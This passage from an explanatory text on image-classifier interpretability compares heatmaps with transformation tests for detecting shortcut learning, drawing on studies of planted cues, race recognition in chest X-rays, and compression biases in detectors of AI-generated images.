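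| Images | Ordinary training | Undertrained | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Stylized | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Extreme color values | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| 2 × 2 patch shuffle | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| 4 × 4 patch shuffle | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

As expected from the maps, the adversarially trained network did much better than the ordinary one with extreme color values and much worse with shuffled patches. Its advantage on stylized images was only 3 points, though it was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller photographs (18.8% compared with 7.3%). The undertrained network also lost more than the ordinary one when patches were shuffled, so adversarial training doesn't account for all of the difference on that test.

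The maps alone would have been weaker evidence. Zhang and Zhu compared them mainly by eye, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny pixel changes, while a gradient measures how strongly the output responds to them. The training might therefore make the maps sparser regardless of which property the network uses. Contours in a map also don't show whether the network uses local or global shape, and adversarial training barely improved performance on the visual anagrams described earlier.

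### Adding "what" to "where"

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, tried to make heatmaps show which property a model used as well as where it was. Their method divides a class score among the network's units, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. If a unit's share, called its relevance, is 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activity, the inputs receive 6 and 2. To map one concept, such as fur, the method passes relevance only through the channel that represents it. It then shows image regions where that channel contributed most to the same class.

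For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe, but didn't show whether color or shape mattered. The new method separated the evidence into several channels. The example images for the two channels that contributed most to the prediction showed dotted plumage, and those for another channel were all red. This suggests that the network used both color and texture.

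The names of the concepts are still a person's interpretation. A channel whose examples all show red spots might respond to the color, the round shape or both, and recoloring the spots would help show which. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, argue that units respond to object parts only as recurring patches that help separate the classes, so a unit that seems to detect eyes may not represent an eye as people understand it. Achtibat and colleagues also found a channel that helped a network recognize watermarks on pictures of safes, the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider's webs, which "thin white lines" describes better than any one of those names.

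Looking at a channel's examples doesn't show whether the network needs that channel. Achtibat and colleagues therefore took one picture of a safe with a watermark and switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The watermark had helped the network, but the network could still recognize the safe without those channels.

The researchers also tested whether their concept-based explanations help people. They trained one network to use a thick black border around images and another to ignore it, then asked groups of 25 people whether the border had influenced a prediction. People who saw the concept-based explanations answered correctly 89% of the time when the border had influenced the prediction and 73% when it hadn't. The figures were 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% with integrated gradients. The integrated gradients group did about as well as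 guessing but was the most confident. All the participants knew which artifact to look for, and the border occupied a separate part of the image. The study therefore doesn't show how well people could tell color from shape when both occupy the same pixels, as they do on the flicker's head.

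## Heatmaps tested on models with a known shortcut

If a heatmap of an ordinary cat classifier highlights the cat's flank, nobody can check whether it is right, because nobody knows what the classifier learned. Researchers therefore add an artificial signal, such as a small tag in the corner, to the training images of one class, and the network learns to associate the signal with that class. They then know at least one thing that a correct heatmap should highlight.

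*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Heatmaps usually located the shortcut when it was a visible tag, but not when it was a blurred background. They also often highlighted a tag that the network wasn't using.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays from five stages of growth, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a Gaussian blur of the background. In the hand data, for example, the tag marked X-rays of children who had not yet reached puberty.

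To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they took images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They then added the cue and calculated

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class / images tested

If a network assigns 400 hand X-rays to growth stages other than "pre-puberty", and 360 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the researchers add the tag, its score is 360/400 = 0.9. A network counted as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

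The study judges heatmaps against the spurious score, which is a transformation test. The test controls well for how unfamiliar the altered images are, because the researchers know in advance which class the answers should switch to and the same tag hardly affects the normal networks.

However, the score is closer to a measure of preference than of reliance, because the bones in an altered X-ray indicate one class and the tag indicates another. Measuring reliance would require removing the tag from images of the class it indicates. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that used both tests, with a patch added to photographs of dogs. As researchers added the patch to more of the dog training images, accuracy fell on ships with the patch and on dogs without it.

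The two thresholds also exclude networks with scores between 0.1 and 0.85. Many real networks may depend on a shortcut to that intermediate degree.

### How well the heatmaps matched the cue

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using SSIM, the similarity index described earlier. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Their three measures of reliability compare different pairs of maps:

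| Measure | Maps compared | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | A reliant network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | The heatmap locates the cue |
| Cause for concern | Maps from a reliant and a normal network for an image without the cue | The reliant network's heatmap gives no warning |
| False alarm | Maps from a reliant and a normal network for an image with the cue | The heatmap looks similar whether or not the network uses the cue |

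The next table gives the results for hand X-rays, with the tag before the slash and the blur after it.

| Heatmap method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.51 |

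All four methods located the tag much better than the blur. On the dog photographs, detection scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for the tag and 0.29 to 0.35 for the blur. The knee X-rays showed the same pattern. The exact figures for the blur are uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

The ideal map for the blur is also questionable because it marks the whole background. A network could detect the blur from one small patch, and an accurate heatmap would then score poorly. Even a heatmap that matched the ideal would show only that the background mattered, not that its blur did.

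False alarms are a problem even for the visible tag. The researchers also compared the normal networks' heatmaps with the ideal map of the tag. For dog photographs, SmoothGrad scored 0.73 on normal networks and 0.76 on networks that relied on the tag, while the plain gradient scored 0.76 on normal networks and 0.71 on reliant ones. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag therefore couldn't conclude that the network used it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had found that some methods tend to mark unimportant features as important.

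The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that heatmaps of images without the cue don't reveal a reliant network. But for the tag, three of the four methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps of reliant and normal networks did differ. This difference is a useful warning only if it's larger than the usual difference between two normal networks, and the measure doesn't include that comparison.

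This measure also makes the task harder than it often is in practice. An engineer who doesn't know that tags matter may still have plenty of tagged images, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) tested that situation on chest X-rays, with cues planted in the same proportion of training and test images. SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes on average when combined with other parts, located a hospital tag very well but had trouble with thin bright lines. SHAP scored whole patches in this experiment, and a tag is more likely than a long line to fit inside one. Guided backpropagation gave the cue similar scores whether or not the network relied on it. This fits the earlier randomization tests, in which its heatmaps hardly depended on what the network had learned.

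### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the classifier's predictions.

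The other two explanations were TCAV and a list of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as pictures with a tag. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning: normal network | No warning: reliant network | Warning: normal network | Warning: reliant network |
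|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had received the warning and used TCAV gave the network that relied on the tag a median rating below the middle of the scale. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps in the researchers' other tests. But like a transformation test, TCAV can only test for a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

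SmoothGrad may have helped a little, since its users rated the reliant network one point lower than the normal one. But people who had the warning and no explanation rated the reliant network one point higher, so a one-point difference is weak evidence. The study also provides little evidence about experts, since only 51 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

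Heatmaps can also draw people's attention away from properties that have no specific location. In the user study from *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw heatmaps more often named legs, tails and outlines as important to the classifier, and less often named color and background.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people can't see it. They tested this by training a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a network that relied on the shortcut or a normal one.

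For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 normal ones to recognize simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, which would be about 50% if the explanations contained no usable evidence.

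The score comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The researchers report accuracy instead because real classifiers fell short of this ideal and their loss was hard to estimate.

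The next table gives the scores for integrated gradients heatmaps on two image datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The "unrelated" columns include only images without a cue, from classes in which the researchers had not planted one.

| Cue | dSprites: all | dSprites: unrelated | 3dshapes: all | 3dshapes: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
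| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The heatmaps contained evidence even of the noise, which has no particular location. On 3dshapes, the second classifier could tell almost perfectly which networks relied on the cue from heatmaps of images unrelated to it. But the researchers saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

Cardozo and colleagues also showed that SSIM can be a poor basis for judging heatmaps. In a simple test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, close to the perfect map's score of 1. The second classifier reached 51% with the noise and 82% with the perfect maps.

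These results show that heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut even when the cue isn't visible. They don't justify the usual practice of having a person look at a few heatmaps, or show that the method can detect an unknown cue in a real network. The researchers needed 200 networks to train and test a classifier for each cue, and they had to know the cue to build the networks that relied on it. Someone who knows the cue that well can add it to images and count how many predictions change, which requires only the network being tested. A better test of the method would be to train the second classifier on networks with one cue and apply it to networks with another.

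### Networks that can only use the planted cue

A network that responds to a tag in an X-ray may also use the bones, so an accurate heatmap might highlight both. Adebayo and colleagues compare heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, which would give this heatmap a lower score. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem by assigning labels to bird photographs at random and then changing part of each photograph with a positive label. Because only this change predicted the label, a network with high accuracy had to be using it.

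The researchers used five cues: a blurred border, a darker center, a vertical band with shifted hues, a band of noisy pixels, and a watermark. They measured what share of a heatmap's total score fell in the region where the cue could appear:

attribution share = Σ |s_i| over pixels in the region / Σ |s_i| over all pixels

Here s_i is the score of pixel i. An accurate heatmap should have a share close to 100%, while a random one's would equal the fraction of the image that the region covers. On networks with over 95% accuracy, SHAP did best, but its share averaged only 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. The other 31% fell on parts of the image with no information about the label.

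Most heatmaps also failed to show the network's growing dependence on the cue during training. As accuracy rose, SHAP gave more weight to the watermark, but the trend was weak or erratic for other methods and cues. Heatmaps were even worse at showing that a network had given a negative answer because a watermark was missing.

All five cues covered only part of the image, so the experiment doesn't test a color shift across the whole photograph. The attribution share couldn't measure reliance on such a shift, because any heatmap, even one made of random numbers, has a share of 100% when the cue covers every pixel.

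Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using a heatmap method to inspect a network, developers train another network that is certain to use a known cue and check that the heatmap highlights it. Passing this test makes the method more credible for similar cues, but passing it with a watermark is little evidence that the method can reveal reliance on blur or hue.

### Comparing heatmaps across a dataset

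A more recent method compares many heatmaps to find differences between networks. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested it on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize blond hair from 10,000 photographs that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond, so it could use gender as a shortcut.

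They compared this hair network with one trained on more balanced data and with another trained to predict gender. For each network, they divided the heatmaps into regions, ranked the regions by importance in every image, and took each region's median rank. They then removed from the hair and gender networks' rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking could predict, and correlated what was left. For a ResNet-50, the correlation was about 0.96, so the hair network had shifted toward the regions that the gender network used. The correlation fell as the training data became more balanced.

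This comparison can reveal a shortcut that nobody would notice in a single heatmap, but it requires a named attribute, a balanced reference network and images in which the same parts appear in roughly the same places. It also shows only which regions matter, not which properties within them matter.

### Which tool suits which cue

The table compares the two tools for five kinds of cue.

| Cue | Transformation test | Heatmap |
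|---|---|---|
| Local and visible, such as a tag | Adding or removing the cue tests its effect directly, once someone suspects it | Can reveal where the cue is, but may also highlight a tag the network doesn't use |
| Texture | Smoothing or changing the texture tests its effect, but also alters contours | Usually covers the object, as it would for a network that uses shape |
| Global color | Grayscale and wrong hues test different kinds of dependence | Can't separate color from other properties of the same pixels |
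| Frequency signature | Filters can reveal it, but may miss redundant frequencies | Has no single location to mark |
| Unknown | Detects the cue only if one of the chosen transformations happens to disrupt it | May reveal a visible, local cue in the images someone inspects; often misses blur and other diffuse cues |

Unlike a heatmap, a transformation test requires a hypothesis about which property matters, and it can't locate the cue if it changes the whole image. But a heatmap can reveal a cue only if someone inspects an image that contains it and the heatmap is computed for the class associated with it. Summarizing many heatmaps can help with rare cues. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that combining scores for meaningful parts of images revealed planted shortcuts that occurred in only a small share of the images.

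Trained classifiers can share a heatmap, as the toy cat classifiers did. In an example from *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), the heatmaps of a pointy-nose classifier and a big-nose classifier highlight the same area.

Heatmaps also don't reliably predict how a model will respond to a changed image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for a broad class of methods. Suppose a class score equals x × (2 − x), where x is the brightness of one pixel. If x is 2 and the baseline is 0, integrated gradients gives the pixel an attribution of 0, because the score is 0 at both values. Yet raising x to 3 lowers the score to −3, so an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that the network is insensitive to that pixel.

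An engineer can use a heatmap to choose a region and transformations to test which of its properties matter to the model. If the heatmap highlights the corner of an X-ray, the engineer can cover the tag there, then add the same tag to other X-rays and count the predictions that change. If it highlights a bird's head, the engineer can recolor only the head to test whether the model relies on color, or smooth only the head to test whether it relies on fine texture. Making the same changes elsewhere in the image helps show whether the location matters or the model is sensitive to altered pixels in general.

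## Audits of medical image models and detectors of AI-generated images

Auditors of medical image models don't know in advance which cues a real hospital archive contains, because no one put them there deliberately. Researchers have filtered, shrunk and cut up X-rays to learn how networks recognize a patient's race, but they still can't say which features the networks use. Similar tests of detectors of AI-generated images were more conclusive because the suspected cues, compression and image size, are easy to change.

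### Recognizing race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained CNNs to predict a patient's race from X-rays of the chest, hand and neck, from chest CT scans and from mammograms. Radiologists generally assume that an X-ray doesn't reveal race. The researchers used the race patients reported for themselves and treated it as a social category, not a biological one. The chest X-ray networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, while the other networks distinguished only Black and White patients.

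The researchers measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For Black patients, the AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient from another group. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. Suppose two Black patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two other patients score 0.6 and 0.1. The Black patient has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

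The networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from three hospital systems. When the researchers tested each network on another hospital system's X-rays, the AUC was still 0.91 to 0.98, so the networks hadn't relied only on features specific to one hospital system. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

None of the obvious confounders predicted race nearly as well as the images did. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, a patient's list of diseases with at most 0.61, and breast density combined with age with 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the image network still scored 0.91 to 0.95. A network trained on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group fits this pattern less well, since it reached only 0.75. The paper doesn't discuss why,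 but balancing the groups may have left far fewer training images.

### Every frequency band contains the information

To find out which part of the image carried the information, the researchers filtered the chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and trained a new network on each filtered version. They used low-pass, high-pass and band-pass filters, and notch filters, which remove one band and keep the rest. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, gives the detailed figures. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing White patients from the others. The same type of network reached 0.94 on unfiltered X-rays.

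| Frequency band | Only this band kept | Only this band removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25–50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75–100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The preprint calls the band limits diameters in one place and radii in another, so a limit of 50 means either 25 or 50 cycles per image. On either reading, a network could predict race fairly well from any one band, and no single band was necessary. Networks given low-pass filtered X-rays did well until the limit fell to about 10, when the image was very blurry. Networks given high-pass filtered X-rays did well up to a limit of about 100, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

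The researchers trained a new network for each filter, so these results show that information about race is available throughout the spectrum but do not show which frequencies a network trained on ordinary X-rays uses.

The results suggest that a diagnostic network could still learn race from X-rays filtered before training, because none of these filters came close to eliminating the information about race.

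Lowering the resolution gave a similar result. Again the researchers trained a new network at each size, and the preprint lists these AUCs for Black patients:

| Image size in pixels | AUC |
|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.63 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.72 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.79 |
| 80 × 80 | 0.92 |
| 160 × 160 | 0.96 |
| 320 × 320 | 0.97 |

The network did better than guessing even on 4 × 4 images, which consist of only 16 gray values. In the journal article, AUCs were over 0.95 for all groups at 160 × 160 pixels and above. Most of the information the network can use therefore remains after a considerable loss of detail, although the steady rise in performance between 4 and 160 pixels shows that finer detail adds to it.

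The researchers also divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid. Networks trained without one of the nine patches scored 0.90 or 0.91, whichever patch was missing, so a lettered marker in a corner of the film can't be the main source of the information. Networks trained on a single enlarged patch scored 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row. In the preprint's figures, only the top-row patches were almost as good as the whole image, although Gichoya and colleagues write that a single patch usually was.

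### Blur, noise and covered regions

For blur and noise, the researchers left the network unchanged and altered only the test images. This comes closer to testing what the network relies on, but performance is also more likely to drop because the altered images differ from the training data. The article reports AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred X-rays and 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy ones, while the preprint's table gives 0.59 to 0.64 for blur and 0.64 to 0.72 for noise. The exact values are therefore uncertain. The article's range for blur matches the preprint's range for noise, so it may belong to the noisy images.

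Blur hurt the network badly on either set of figures. In the preprint's table, the AUC for White patients fell from 0.94 to 0.62, which leaves (0.62 − 0.5)/(0.94 − 0.5), or about 27%, of the margin over guessing. The network may have relied on fine detail, but networks trained on low-pass images learned to predict race without that detail. Blurred images can therefore still contain much of the information, and the unchanged network may have been unable to use it. The preprint doesn't give the width of the blur, so we can't match it to one of the low-pass filters and compare the results directly.

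The researchers made Grad-CAM heatmaps for all the types of image, and five radiologists found no anatomical structure that the heatmaps consistently highlighted. This is some evidence against a small visible cue, since heatmaps usually located the planted hospital tags described earlier. The model may still have relied on a diffuse cue, which heatmaps often fail to reveal.

The researchers then covered the highlighted part of each chest X-ray with a rectangle and ran the original network again. The AUC was still at least 0.67 according to the article, and 0.79 to 0.88 according to the preprint, so much of the information the network could use lay outside the highlighted region. The decrease in AUC is harder to interpret without a control that covers other places with rectangles of the same size.

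A similar test compared the lungs with the rest of the picture. The unchanged network evidently didn't need the lungs, which most chest X-rays are meant to examine. It scored 0.85 to 0.87 on images showing everything except the lungs, and 0.68 to 0.74 on images showing only the lungs.

### Gray values and the position of the patient

In a later experiment, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) calculated the percentage of pixels at each gray value in each of 298,827 X-rays (*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*). Shuffling an image's pixels would not change these percentages, so they contain no information about shape or texture. The percentages alone still carried information about race.

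Part of the information must therefore lie in how light and dark values are distributed. Gichoya and colleagues had found that average brightness values for different tissues predicted race no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), so the useful information is apparently in the details of the distribution. Bone isn't essential, because networks still reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96 when they were trained on images with all pixels brighter than 60% of the maximum clipped, which removes most of the contrast in bone. But gray values probably aren't the whole explanation, because networks also learned to predict race from high-pass images, which lack broad differences in brightness.

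Gray values depend on the patient's body and on how the hospital takes the picture. In a posteroanterior X-ray the beam enters through the back, and in an anteroposterior one it enters through the front. Staff often take anteroposterior X-rays with a portable machine at the bedside of very ill patients. Yayan (2026) warns in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* that the choice of view is closely associated with the patient's condition, so it reflects both technique and illness.

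Gichoya and colleagues argue that imaging technique is unlikely to explain their results. In two of their datasets, all patients were imaged in the same hospital locations with the same procedures, presumably regardless of race. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment also maintained their performance. These checks make scanner differences a less plausible explanation, but one hospital can still take different views of different patients. If one group had bedside X-rays more often, the view would contain information about race. An auditor could test this by measuring the AUC separately for each view, or by giving all groups the same mix of views in the training data. If the AUC fell substantially, a developer could remove some of the information about race by choosing which images to use, which no frequency filter had managed to do.

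### Information in a network that its answers don't use

The researchers had trained all of these networks to predict race. A hospital would be more concerned about a diagnostic network that uses race without anyone's knowledge. Banerjee and colleagues therefore took a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze all its layers except the last, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The resulting network predicted race with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. They concluded that diagnostic networks are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

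The first half of that conclusion has good support. According to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, disease networks for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images contain substantial information about patients' age, race and sex. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a simple readout from a chest X-ray network identified such attributes better than three experienced radiologists did. The second half doesn't follow, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. A network's last layer may combine features one way to predict disease, while a new last layer combines the same features another way to predict race.

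For example, suppose there are two features, x₁ and x₂. The disease layer computes x₁ + x₂ and outputs "ill" if the sum is positive. A new layer computes x₁ − x₂ and outputs "group A" if the difference is positive.

| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | Diagnosis | x₁ − x₂ | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Ill | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Ill | −1 | B |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | Healthy | 1 | A |
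| 4 | −2 | −1 | −3 | Healthy | −1 | B |

The new layer identifies every patient's group, but the group has no effect on the diagnosis. Patients 1 and 2 belong to different groups and get the same disease score. If the illness were more common in group A, however, a disease layer trained on such patients might learn to give x₁ more weight than x₂. The disease score would then depend on the group, but the new layer would still identify every patient's group, just as it did before.

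A difference in performance between racial groups doesn't prove that a network uses race, because differences in age and in how common each disease is can change error rates even if the network ignores race. In the Boston data, fluid around the lungs appears in 27% of White patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients' X-rays, and the Black patients are younger on average. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images so that the groups matched on age and disease rates, part of the difference in error rates disappeared. They recommend combining such resampling with inspecting the network's features and training networks on disease and race together.

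### Removing race from a network's features

If no image filter can remove race, an experimenter can try to remove it inside the network. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with six general-purpose networks and 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. For each X-ray, they took the list of numbers from the network's final layer. They calculated how much of each number a linear formula could predict from the patient's race, subtracted that part, and trained a new linear classifier on the remainder to detect ten conditions. Then

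dependence = AUC before removal − AUC after removal

In the example above, the averages are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5 for group A, and x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.5 for group B. Subtracting each group's averages from its patients' values turns patients 1 and 2 into (1.5, 1.5) and patients 3 and 4 into (−1.5, −1.5). The group can no longer be read from these values, and all the diagnoses stay the same, so the dependence is 0.

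The researchers repeated the calculation for 24 patient attributes, including 20 other illnesses. The table shows the results for three attributes, averaged over networks and conditions.

| Attribute removed | AUC for reading the attribute | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three attributes to detect, but removing it reduced performance the most. This would be expected if a classifier uses whatever is associated with the condition it has to detect, since heart failure often causes an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. How strongly an attribute was associated with a condition explained about half of the variation in how much the classifier depended on that attribute.

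The small figure for race is good evidence that these classifiers can do without the linear component of the race information. It is weaker evidence that they didn't use it, because the researchers trained a new classifier after each removal. As in the remove-and-retrain experiments, the new classifier may have replaced the missing information with something else. The removal was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict race from the edited numbers with an AUC of 0.91. A more complex diagnostic network might therefore use what was left. A stronger, nonlinear form of removal gave the same ranking of the five attributes tested, with race and sex at the bottom.

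Removing race barely narrowed the gap in AUC between the groups with the best and worst results, which averaged 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 after it. Kim, Kim and colleagues suggest that this gap comes mainly from how conditions appear and how common they are in each group, along with chance variation in the smaller groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests whether unfairness in a model's results varies with how strongly the model encodes an attribute. Such a relationship is more direct evidence of a shortcut than a measurement of unfairness or encoding alone.

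### Compression in detectors of AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images classifies images as real or generated. Its developers hope that it learns traces of the generating process, but the generated images in a training set may also differ from the photographs in ways unrelated to how they were made. According to *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024), the real images in some datasets are all JPEG files, while the generated ones are saved in a lossless format. A network could therefore separate the classes by detecting the block edges that JPEG compression leaves.

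Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used collection of real and generated images, learn from JPEG compression and image size. Size can become a cue because generators tend to produce images of a few fixed sizes, while photographs vary. Scaling them all to the size the network expects smooths the two classes by different amounts.

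A drop in accuracy on compressed test images would not have proved the point about JPEG, because compression also weakens fine traces of the generating process, so a detector that uses the intended evidence may fail too. Two hypothetical detectors show which tests separate these explanations. One labels an image "real" whenever it has JPEG marks. The other labels an image "generated" whenever it has a generator's traces, which survive light compression but not heavy compression.

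| Test image | Detector using JPEG marks | Detector using generator traces |
|---|---|---|
| Real, JPEG | Real | Real |
| Generated, lossless | Generated | Generated |
| Generated, heavy JPEG | Real | Real |
| Generated, light JPEG | Real | Generated |
| Real, lossless | Generated | Real |

Both detectors classify every image in the original dataset correctly, and both miss every generated image after heavy compression. They disagree in the last two rows, where the file format suggests one class and the image's origin the other. These rows work like a cue-conflict test, with the advantage that the format can be changed without visibly changing the picture. The last row is particularly useful because storing a real photograph without loss adds no damage that could explain an error. The photograph must never have been compressed, because converting a JPEG to a lossless format preserves its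 block edges.

Grommelt and colleagues matched the compression and size of real and generated images, then compared the detectors again. The detectors were now substantially more robust to JPEG compression, and their results on images from generators they had not been trained on changed significantly. This change would make sense if the detectors had been relying on compression. A detector that relies on JPEG artifacts will seem to recognize any new generator whose images are all lossless. Size could have the opposite effect, making a detector fail on a generator whose images are larger than those in the training set.

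A heatmap would probably have added little here, because compression affects the whole image. It might even have highlighted JPEG ripples along the outline of a face or hand, making it look as if the detector had responded to an anatomical error.

Some later tests match the compression of real and generated images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) recompresses the generated images in a subset of GenImage at a quality close to that of the real ones, leaving 5,000 images of each class. It also uses Synthbuster, a dataset that stores both classes without compression, so a detector can't succeed by finding JPEG marks. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* instead reports results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed real images. This split is useful even though the detector relies on a model of real images and doesn't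 learn the difference between two training classes, because compression could change how well an image fits that model.

Even when the files are matched, a detector can rely on subject matter if the photographs show mostly animals and the generated pictures mostly people. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm* therefore also tests detectors on images generated from automatic descriptions of real photographs, so that both classes show similar scenes. A detector that succeeds on both kinds of matched data must be using something other than compression or subject matter, but these tests don't identify what. Frequency filters could narrow it down if the experimenter applies the same filter to both classes.
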